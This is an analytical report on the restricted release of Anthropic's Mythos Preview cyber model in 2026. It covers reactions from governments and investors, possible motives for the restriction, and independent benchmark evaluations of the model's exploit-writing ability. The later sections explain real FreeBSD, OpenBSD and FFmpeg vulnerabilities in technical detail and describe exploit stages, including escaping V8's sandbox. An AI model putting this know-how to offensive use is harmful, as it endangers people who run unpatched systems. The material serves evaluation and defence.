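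The meeting took place on launch day, so the publicity that followed cannot have influenced the officials, although details of the model had leaked in late March.

The US government wanted the model for its own agencies too. Earlier in the year it had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos by 17 April. By 29 April, White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies use it despite the label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some agencies had already started testing Mythos alongside other companies' best cyber models, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), so restricted access alone does not explain the government's interest.

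European officials had much less information about the model. Politico checked with eight national cybersecurity agencies and found that only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, The Decoder reported, and the German agency had not been able to test the model. In late April the Bundesbank argued that European banks could not realistically test their defences without Mythos, according to CCStartup, and the European Central Bank began asking lenders how they were preparing for AI-powered attacks. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quoted a demand for access "on equal terms". By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

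These requests show that officials thought the model mattered, but restriction also makes demand more visible. A central bank can buy a product on general sale without making news, but it has to ask for access to a restricted one, and may ask in public. The Bundesbank could also make its argument without overrating the model, since a bank that thought Anthropic was exaggerating somewhat could still reasonably want to test its systems with whatever an attacker might soon have.

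### Security professionals

Some senior security people took the warning seriously. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, contributed to a briefing that more than 250 other security chiefs edited, according to a blog post by the software company AFFiNE. Google was a Glasswing partner, so Adkins may have known more than the public did. The Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI* advised leaders to focus less on specific tools and more on whether their organisations were ready.

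The security firm CybaVerse surveyed 141 professionals at a London trade show in June. Greenberg reported in *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* that 87% thought advanced AI could increase their organisation's exposure to cyber risk, and 86% thought systems like Mythos would significantly shorten the time attackers need to find and exploit flaws. But 60% agreed that the hype around Mythos was making organisations focus too much on the number of vulnerabilities and too little on which ones matter.

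So most of these professionals expected the technology to be powerful, and many also thought the attention was distorting priorities. But the survey is weak evidence about the effect of the restriction. CybaVerse sells security services, it surveyed whoever came to the show, and its question about hype assumed there was some. It reported no questions about how capable people thought Mythos was, or whether withholding it had affected their opinion.

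### Cybersecurity shares

Investors' reactions are easier to date. The figures below come from Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, Catenaa and ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Release Renewed Pressure on Enterprise Software Stocks, Valuations*. The 27 March figures are given as ranges because the first two sources differ slightly.

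| Date in 2026 | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Leaked drafts describe Mythos | CrowdStrike down 5–7%, Palo Alto Networks down 5–6%, Okta and Zscaler down 6% |
| After the 7 April launch | Anthropic names CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners | CrowdStrike up 6.2%, Palo Alto Networks up nearly 5% |
| 9 April | Investors worry again about AI disruption | Zscaler down 8.6%; Cloudflare, Okta, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne down 4.7–7.7% in morning trading |
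| June | Anthropic puts Fable 5 on general release | Workday and Oracle down 3.1%, Palantir down 3.2% |

CrowdStrike's shares rose when Anthropic named it as a partner, then fell two days later along with those of firms outside the programme. Investors apparently took the capability claims seriously enough to worry about security companies' business. The share movements don't show that the restriction made the claims more convincing, since a model that anyone could buy might have been a more immediate threat to those companies. Zscaler's shares may also have fallen on 9 April because the brokerage BTIG had downgraded them over concerns about demand and competition.

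An *event study* would separate the effect of an announcement from ordinary market movements. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes how researchers estimate a share's normal return from an earlier period, then test whether its return around the announcement differed. Suppose CrowdStrike's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, and the market rose 2% on the day CrowdStrike gained 6.2%. The expected gain would be 2.4%, and the other 3.8 percentage points might be due to Glasswing.

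A benchmark is unreliable if the news being studied also affects it. If bad news about Intel raises AMD's share price, for example, an index that includes AMD is a poor guide to what Intel's shares would otherwise have done. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) discusses this problem. An index of software companies would have a similar flaw here, because news about Mythos affected much of the sector. The period studied must also be short enough to exclude other important news, which is difficult because the leak, the launch and the later sell-off all came within two weeks.

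Nobody appears to have published an event study of the Mythos launch. Even a good one would measure how the whole announcement, rather than the withholding alone, affected other companies' expected profits. It could not cover Anthropic, which was still private and had no daily share price.

### Anthropic's valuation

In February Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, or $380 billion after it. By 15 April investors were offering to invest at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). Two weeks later the company was considering a funding round at more than $900 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026).

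Anthropic's revenue was also rising. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers as revenue hits $30 billion* (2026) put annualised revenue at $30 billion in early April 2026, up from $1 billion at the end of 2024, and Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May. Mythos Preview can't have contributed much of this directly, since it went to about fifty organisations that had up to $100 million in free credits.

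The April offers valued the company at about 27 times its annualised revenue. A later valuation of $965 billion was about 21 times May's annualised revenue, so revenue had grown faster than the valuation. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the $965 billion price required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50%. Mythos may well have made investors more optimistic about reaching such figures, but they could have been impressed by the model's reported abilities and what those implied for future products, regardless of the restriction on access.

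### What the price of Mythos Preview shows

Anthropic said Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. In June Anthropic priced the successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at $10 and $50. A scan that read two million tokens and wrote 200,000 would have cost $75 on Mythos Preview and $30 on either successor. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

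One explanation is that Anthropic could charge more while few people had such a model. Another is that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. In drafts that leaked in March, Anthropic called it "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was trying to make the model much more efficient before any general release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

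Outsiders can't tell from the prices alone which explanation is right. If serving a million input tokens cost Anthropic $20 in April and $5 in June, its margin was $5 both times, and the whole price cut came from lower costs. If it cost $8 both times, the margin fell from $17 to $2, which might mean that exclusivity had been worth a lot.

The prices also don't show what partners would have been willing to pay, because Anthropic set them and the credits let partners use the model for some time without paying.

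The June launch offers a better comparison because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was limited mainly to Glasswing partners and had its cyber safeguards lifted. Both cost the same, so Anthropic charged no premium for restricted access, though some customers might have paid one. A company that says it is restricting a model to protect the public has reason not to be seen charging extra for access.

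### The charge that the restriction was publicity

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing." Altman is not a neutral judge, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Glasswing began, but his charge could still be true.

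Critics could point to the timing, because Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public. An article in Fortune (2026) on 10 April suggested that withholding the model could benefit the company in the long run. The article also mentioned that OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that people would use it to write convincing fake text. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI at the time.

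The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a related criticism in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, accusing Anthropic of using disaster as a marketing tool. He compared the company to the boy who cried wolf, but pointed out that the wolf does eventually come in the story. Thompson argued that if Mythos was not a major threat, a later model would be, so it made sense to let defenders start fixing bugs. His argument supports the restriction even if Anthropic was exaggerating.

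Security expert Bruce Schneier was concerned about the evidence. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* calls the published results for Mythos Preview a "highlight reel". Contractors who checked 198 of the model's reports agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time, but Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Schneier still saw withholding the model as a sign of seriousness, and he wanted independent audits and published performance figures.

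Anthropic's explanation stayed much the same. In April it said it needed better safeguards before a general release, and in June it said the safeguards were good enough and released Fable 5. The leaked drafts had also described unusual cyber capabilities and a slow, security-focused rollout, so Anthropic did not invent this explanation at the last minute. But they were drafts of a launch announcement, which a company planning a publicity campaign would also have written in advance.

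### Other reasons to hold the model back

Anthropic may have had too little computing capacity to offer Mythos Preview widely. Five days before the launch, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Thompson noted that every chip running Mythos would be unavailable for other work, and that offering the model to subscribers who don't pay by usage would make the shortage much worse.

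The White House later opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing to a total of 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials including AI adviser David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint".

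That may have been true of adding about 70 companies but not of a general release. In June Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only about two weeks, after which subscribers would need usage credits until the company had enough capacity. Fable 5 was much cheaper than Mythos Preview, so offering Mythos Preview to everyone in April would probably have been very difficult.

Restricting a model also makes it harder to copy through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Thompson argued that preventing this would help Anthropic keep its prices up. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safety classifier for suspected distillation, which suggests that the company was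 concerned about copying by then.

None of these motives shows whether the capability claims were true. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50% chance that Mythos Preview was as good as Anthropic said, then raised this to 60% on hearing that the company was withholding it. If the observer later learns that Anthropic lacked the servers to sell it widely and would have withheld it anyway, the restriction is no longer evidence of capability, and the estimate should return to 50%. It shouldn't fall below that, because a shortage of servers is not evidence that the model is weak.

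Some commercial motives for withholding a model make more sense if it is strong, since rivals have little reason to copy a mediocre one. But rivals might want to copy a model for its general coding ability even if it isn't exceptional at hacking, so this supports only part of Anthropic's claim.

### What comparison would isolate the restriction?

Anthropic announced the restriction together with the capability claims, warnings and partners, so its effect on the model's perceived value is hard to isolate. If Anthropic had published the capability results a few days before announcing the restriction, researchers could have looked for a change in opinion after the second announcement. The March leak came before the official launch, but it revealed the capability claims and the plan for limited access together.

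The effect of the danger warning is especially hard to separate from that of the restriction, because a warning alone suggests capability. Ding models a laboratory that finds evidence of danger and must decide whether to warn the public, knowing that a rival may respond by speeding up its own research. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning is a sign of progress even if it includes no performance figures. But advanced laboratories also have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they are more likely to stay silent, which makes a voluntary warning a weaker sign of progress.

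Suppose a quarter of laboratories have found evidence of danger. Of these, 60% are advanced, compared with 20% of the others, so 30% of all laboratories are advanced. If the advanced ones issue a warning 40% of the time and the less advanced ones 80% of the time, the chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced is:

(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

A warning should therefore raise an observer's estimate from 30% to 43%. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, the estimate would rise to 60%. In this example, observers are right to think the laboratory more capable after the warning, and they would be right even if it sold its model to everyone. Ding acknowledges that public records aren't enough to distinguish this inference from what people learned directly from Anthropic's benchmark results, or to show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

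Comparing the share prices of security firms inside and outside Glasswing would partly control for the capability claims, since investors in both groups of firms heard them. The difference would show how much investors thought being a partner was worth. It wouldn't separate the benefit of using the model from the prestige of being chosen, or show whether restricting access made the model seem better at finding flaws.

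Comparisons with more openly available models don't isolate the effect of withholding either. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the model Project Glasswing partners had scored 57.2 on one cybersecurity test, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model. If the public models drew less attention, their weaker performance could explain it. Nobody appears to have systematically measured the difference in attention.

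The European Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are ambiguous in the same way. In May, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its latest model while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for Mythos, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 28 May, Commission officials were planning to ask for Mythos in person in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The officials may have wanted Mythos more because they couldn't have it, but they also had reason to think it was the stronger model.

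## What did outside evaluators find when they tested Mythos Preview?

A British government institute, a security company and two academic teams published tests of Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. They generally found it stronger than the public models of the time, especially at writing exploits. The size of the lead they measured varied, partly because they did not all test the same version.

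### Simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test. In a *capture-the-flag* task, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. For example, a website might have a flaw that lets any visitor read files on its server, including the one that contains the flag. Retrieving the correct text proves that the break-in worked. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of several machines, where the model has to link many steps together, such as stealing a password from one machine and using it to enter the next.

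AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

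The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the test barely measured its skill with industrial systems.

These networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, they lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. However, the testers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model was still making progress, so a higher limit would probably have raised its scores.

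AISI got access to the model before launch and published success rates and charts. It did not say who paid for the computing.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appears not to have published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, although some US agencies were testing the model by April. CAISI has published tests of Chinese models, and its test of DeepSeek's V4 shows why it matters who chooses the benchmarks. V4 looked roughly level with the leading American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected. It did worse on several of the benchmarks that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, including a capture-the-flag test.

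### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI's first results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the model saved during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, explained in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Glasswing partners received a stronger version on 7 April.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table combines AISI's two reports with Epoch AI's note that no other model had finished Cooling Tower. The second report is *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

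| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |

People who said that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview were therefore right about the early checkpoint. The two models also scored similarly on AISI's capture-the-flag tests. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%.

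The newer checkpoint did better, but ten attempts is a small sample. If two equally good models had nine successes between them on The Last Ones, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower results also favour the newer checkpoint, which makes a real difference more likely, but results from two ranges aren't enough to tell how large that difference was.

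Restricted access made the confusion harder to clear up. If the April version had been on sale, anyone who doubted the published scores could have run it and seen that it did better than those scores. In this case, some outsiders probably underestimated the withheld tool.

### Tests that had become too easy

If an accountant and a mathematician both score 98% on a school arithmetic test, the test can't show which of them is better at mathematics. Evaluators call a test *saturated* when the best models already score close to the highest achievable score, which may be below 100% because some questions are faulty.

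By spring, the strongest models could solve nearly all of AISI's shorter tasks. The six hardest would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once the testers removed the token limit. AISI normally uses these tasks to estimate the longest job a model can complete reliably, but it had no tasks long enough to find where either model stops being reliable.

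Epoch AI thought the same problem affected many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models. One was CyberGym, where a model reads a description of an old vulnerability and has to make the program crash. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so a perfect score isn't realistic. Models with similar scores on such a test can still differ a lot in ability.

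### XBOW's tests on websites

The security company XBOW uses AI models to attack its customers' websites, with their permission, and report what they find. XBOW published its results on Mythos Preview on 12 May, about two months after Anthropic invited it to assess the model, so the work began before launch. XBOW did not say which checkpoint it used or who paid for the assessment.

The main test in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) uses open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. The model gets 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it finds the flaw and demonstrates a working attack. The paper reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the applications' source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 of 100 vulnerabilities, for example, a 42% reduction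 would mean Mythos Preview missed 29.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 looked much larger when XBOW counted the tokens each model wrote and converted success rates into odds than when it counted actions. Odds are useful for comparing models that both succeed most of the time, but they can make a modest improvement sound dramatic. For example, raising a success rate from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1.

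Anthropic later quoted XBOW's judgment that Mythos Preview had "absolutely unprecedented precision" per token. But XBOW expected those tokens to cost five times as much as an Opus model's. When XBOW compared the models by estimated running cost, Mythos Preview was not the best choice. Ziegler suggested that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer would often be better.

The model's judgment was also uneven. XBOW asked several models whether particular scripts were safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview tended to apply the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 tended to follow their intent. Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, scored 90.1%, though XBOW had tuned the instructions for it.

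XBOW found that Mythos Preview was better at reading code than at proving that an attack worked. Its score fell more when it lost access to the live website than when it lost access to the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. XBOW sells software that lets models work safely on live websites, so this finding suits its business. The finding is still plausible, because an attack that looks right from reading the code may fail when someone tries it.

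### ExploitBench

By May, articles about Mythos Preview ranged from predictions that it would end human security testing to complaints that it was overhyped. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) was an attempt to settle the matter with data, a co-author told readers of Bugcrowd, a security company. The benchmark tested nine models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model received the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, then had 300 turns (each one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool) to write an exploit.

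Many earlier tests counted a crash as success. But crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it, so ExploitBench records how far a model gets. An exploit writer usually has to trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, get out of the sandbox, and run their own code. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three tries.

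| Stage reached, out of 41 vulnerabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained information or control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The models had fairly similar results in the early stages but very different ones at the end. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool, also exploited one vulnerability to run its own code. Mythos Preview did this with 16 vulnerabilities when the testers added reminders during the task, and with 21 in total across the two set-ups.

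These scores would be difficult to get by cheating. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grading software puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It runs this test three times, with a different memory layout each time, and the exploit has to work in all three. Models submitted 429 exploits that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit. The vulnerabilities were public, so a model might have learned useful techniques from published accounts, but it could not succeed by copying an old exploit with its addresses unchanged.

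In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another exploit writer had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex. Lee's account is more persuasive than a similar one from Anthropic would be, because Lee knew, before seeing the result, what an expert had thought possible.

Mythos Preview was expensive here too, averaging $204 per attempt compared with $51 for GPT-5.5, but spending more on GPT-5.5 might not have closed the gap. Lee and Brumley found that models got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the weaker models had only needed more time, most of their failures should have come at the 300-turn limit. The researchers also used the public models through their ordinary interfaces, so safeguards may have held some of them back, though GPT-5.5 got too far to have been blocked completely.

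Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic but did not run it themselves. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), the company ran all the Claude trials and sent the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. At the average price, the 123 main attempts would have cost about $25,000, which Anthropic presumably paid. The researchers published transcripts only for the public models, so other people can't check how Mythos Preview got its results.

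### ExploitGym

ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software, with 898 real vulnerabilities, all since patched, in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the vulnerability and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a protected flag. An AI judge then checks whether the model used the intended vulnerability or found an easier way in.

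In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) first ran the test with standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
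| All (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Of the other models, GPT-5.4 came closest, with 54 successes without the defences, while Opus 4.6 had 15. The tested version of GPT-5.5 dates from 23 April, so the gap between Mythos Preview and the best public model was much wider at launch than two weeks later.

The V8 results help explain why Mythos Preview's lead looks so much larger on ExploitBench. With defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 V8 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 exploited 27. With defences on, as they always are in ExploitBench, the counts were 17 and 3. Mythos Preview seems to have been particularly good at getting past V8's defences, but GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel both with and without defences. GPT-5.5 also solved 29 tasks that Mythos Preview did not.

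The size of the lead also depends on what counts as success. If flags captured by an easier route are included, Mythos Preview captured 226 and GPT-5.5 captured 210. The stricter count better measures how well a model can exploit a particular flaw, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

Anthropic was also involved in this test. Academic researchers designed it, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees were among the authors, and their companies gave feedback and helped with access. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. Wang and colleagues say the model received adjusted instructions in an extra file, whereas Cheng and colleagues say all models had identical prompts. The accounts conflict even though they share two authors, and nobody has shown how much the extra file helped.

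Only a Claude-based judge checked Anthropic's trials, while two different judges checked most of the others. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts on 58 cases, Claude made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit of the wrong vulnerability. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, far too few to explain its lead of 37.

Calling GPT-5.5 the best public model is slightly misleading, because the researchers tested it through OpenAI's trusted-access programme with its safeguards off. With the default safeguards on and the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits, and the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model had used any tools. Ordinary customers could therefore buy the model but not get it to do this work, at least by asking directly.

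### Epoch AI's combined index

No single test settles how far ahead Mythos Preview was, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen. Most of them measure exploitation more than discovery.

Epoch AI first adjusted some scores for tasks that are probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities could lead to code execution, so Epoch AI set full marks at 65% of the 898 vulnerabilities, or about 584. This raised Mythos Preview's score for its 157 successes from 17% to 27%.

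The next step was to put all the models on one scale. Epoch AI's method does this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Different models had taken different tests, so a plain average would favor those given easier ones. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 40%. Model A has the higher average, but model B is probably more capable.

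Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the results of leading models since early 2025 and calculated how many months sooner each new model reached its score than the line predicted. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models probably beat the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. The Mythos Preview figure is for the April version. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5.

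The index is less independent of Anthropic than its number of benchmarks suggests. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on all of these except AISI's ranges. It also worked with outside researchers to develop SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can steal simulated funds from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency).

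The SCONE-bench score may have exaggerated Mythos Preview's lead somewhat. Epoch AI gave the model 100% because Anthropic had said that it exploited every vulnerability tested. But Anthropic was describing an updated set of 12 contracts, and most of the other models' scores seem to come from the original set of 405. Missing data had the opposite effect, because the index included Cooling Tower scores for older models but not for the April version of Mythos Preview, the only model to finish that range. AISI had not published its average score.

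Even with these problems, there is good evidence for Epoch AI's main conclusion that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models and GPT-5.5 at turning vulnerabilities into exploits. The evidence that it was much better at finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. The closest was an internal Anthropic test in which the model had to find a flaw before exploiting it. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

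Companies disclosed far more vulnerabilities after launch, but spending on the search also rose sharply. If a company spends ten times as much and finds five times as many flaws, it still can't tell whether the new model is better than the old one. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lay in reporting fewer false positives and better judging which flaws were serious. Both would save people a lot of checking, and the model's skill at exploitation helps with both, since a working exploit proves a flaw is real.

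### How the scores compare with later models

Anthropic's own Mythos 5 slightly overtook Mythos Preview in June. On the security lab Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview finished 29.2%.

OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol then nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploitation. In an OpenAI table quoted by the security vendor Penligent, Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview 74.2% and Mythos 5 78%. Sol also scored 33.7% on ExploitGym, almost double Mythos Preview's 17%, but Sol had a longer run. That makes the comparison unfair to Mythos Preview, which kept solving new tasks when Wang and colleagues gave it six hours instead of two. As with GPT-5.5, Sol's scores show what it could do without the restrictions that stop the public version from doing most such work.

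Models that anyone can download were further behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched the best models from four months earlier on AISI's shorter tasks, but warned that this did not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, another Chinese model, significantly below the newest leading models.

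GPT-6 Cyber, Gemini 4 Carbon and newer versions of Mythos came out in the autumn. By December, Mythos Preview had lost the lead that outside evaluators had measured in the spring and was no longer among the strongest models.

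## Can publicly available models find the same vulnerabilities?

Outside evaluators learned much more about how well Mythos Preview exploits vulnerabilities than about how well it finds them. But once a few of the vulnerabilities it found were public, anyone could give the same code to another model and test whether it found them too. Within days of the launch, the security company AISLE reported that even small, cheap models found them. Some press coverage was triumphant, such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

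Later tests gave very different answers, mostly because the testers did different amounts of the searching themselves.

### The flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg

When Mythos Preview launched, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe only a few. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explained three that most later tests used.

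The simplest was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The flaw is in the code that checks the identity of computers requesting shared files. FreeBSD sets aside a 128-byte buffer, fills 32 bytes with a header, and then copies in data from the other computer without checking that it fits in the remaining 96. An earlier check allows up to 400 bytes of data, so as many as 304 can overflow the buffer. To find the flaw, a reader has to notice that the buffer has a fixed size, that the other computer controls the length of the data, and that the code never compares the two. All of this is visible in one function, apart from the 400-byte limit.

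A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, is much harder to see. When two computers exchange data, the receiver confirms which bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checks that the end of each confirmed range is plausible but doesn't check the start. This is usually harmless, but the numbers that mark positions in the data wrap around like the hours on a clock, where six o'clock is both six hours before twelve and six hours after it. A start far enough out of range can therefore seem to come both before a gap and after all the confirmed data. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to it, and crashes. No single line looks dangerous, so a reader has to spot the missing check, realise that a seemingly impossible condition can occur, and work out what happens to the list.

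The third flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice owns each part of the picture, using the number 65,535 to mean "no owner". But nothing limits the number of slices. If a frame has enough slices, a real one gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats empty space as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Normal videos have only a few slices per frame, so the problem never arises by accident. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

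Anthropic didn't tell Mythos Preview where these flaws were. The model ranked each project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, separate copies of it searched different files, and a final copy reviewed the reports. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw with no human help after the initial request.

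### Recognising a flaw in the right function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, described the company's first test. Fort gave eight models the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and told them that part of its input came from the network. All eight recognised the overflow in a single response. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that uses 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

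The models did worse on the OpenBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. The models also had help with the hardest step. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that Fort's prompt told them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

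A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this check with more models, running most of them three times. Every model found the flaw in the old code every time. GPT-OSS-120b correctly cleared the patched code three times out of three, Qwen3 32B twice and Codestral once, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm every time. The original success of those last three models shows little, because they gave much the same answer whether or not the flaw was there.

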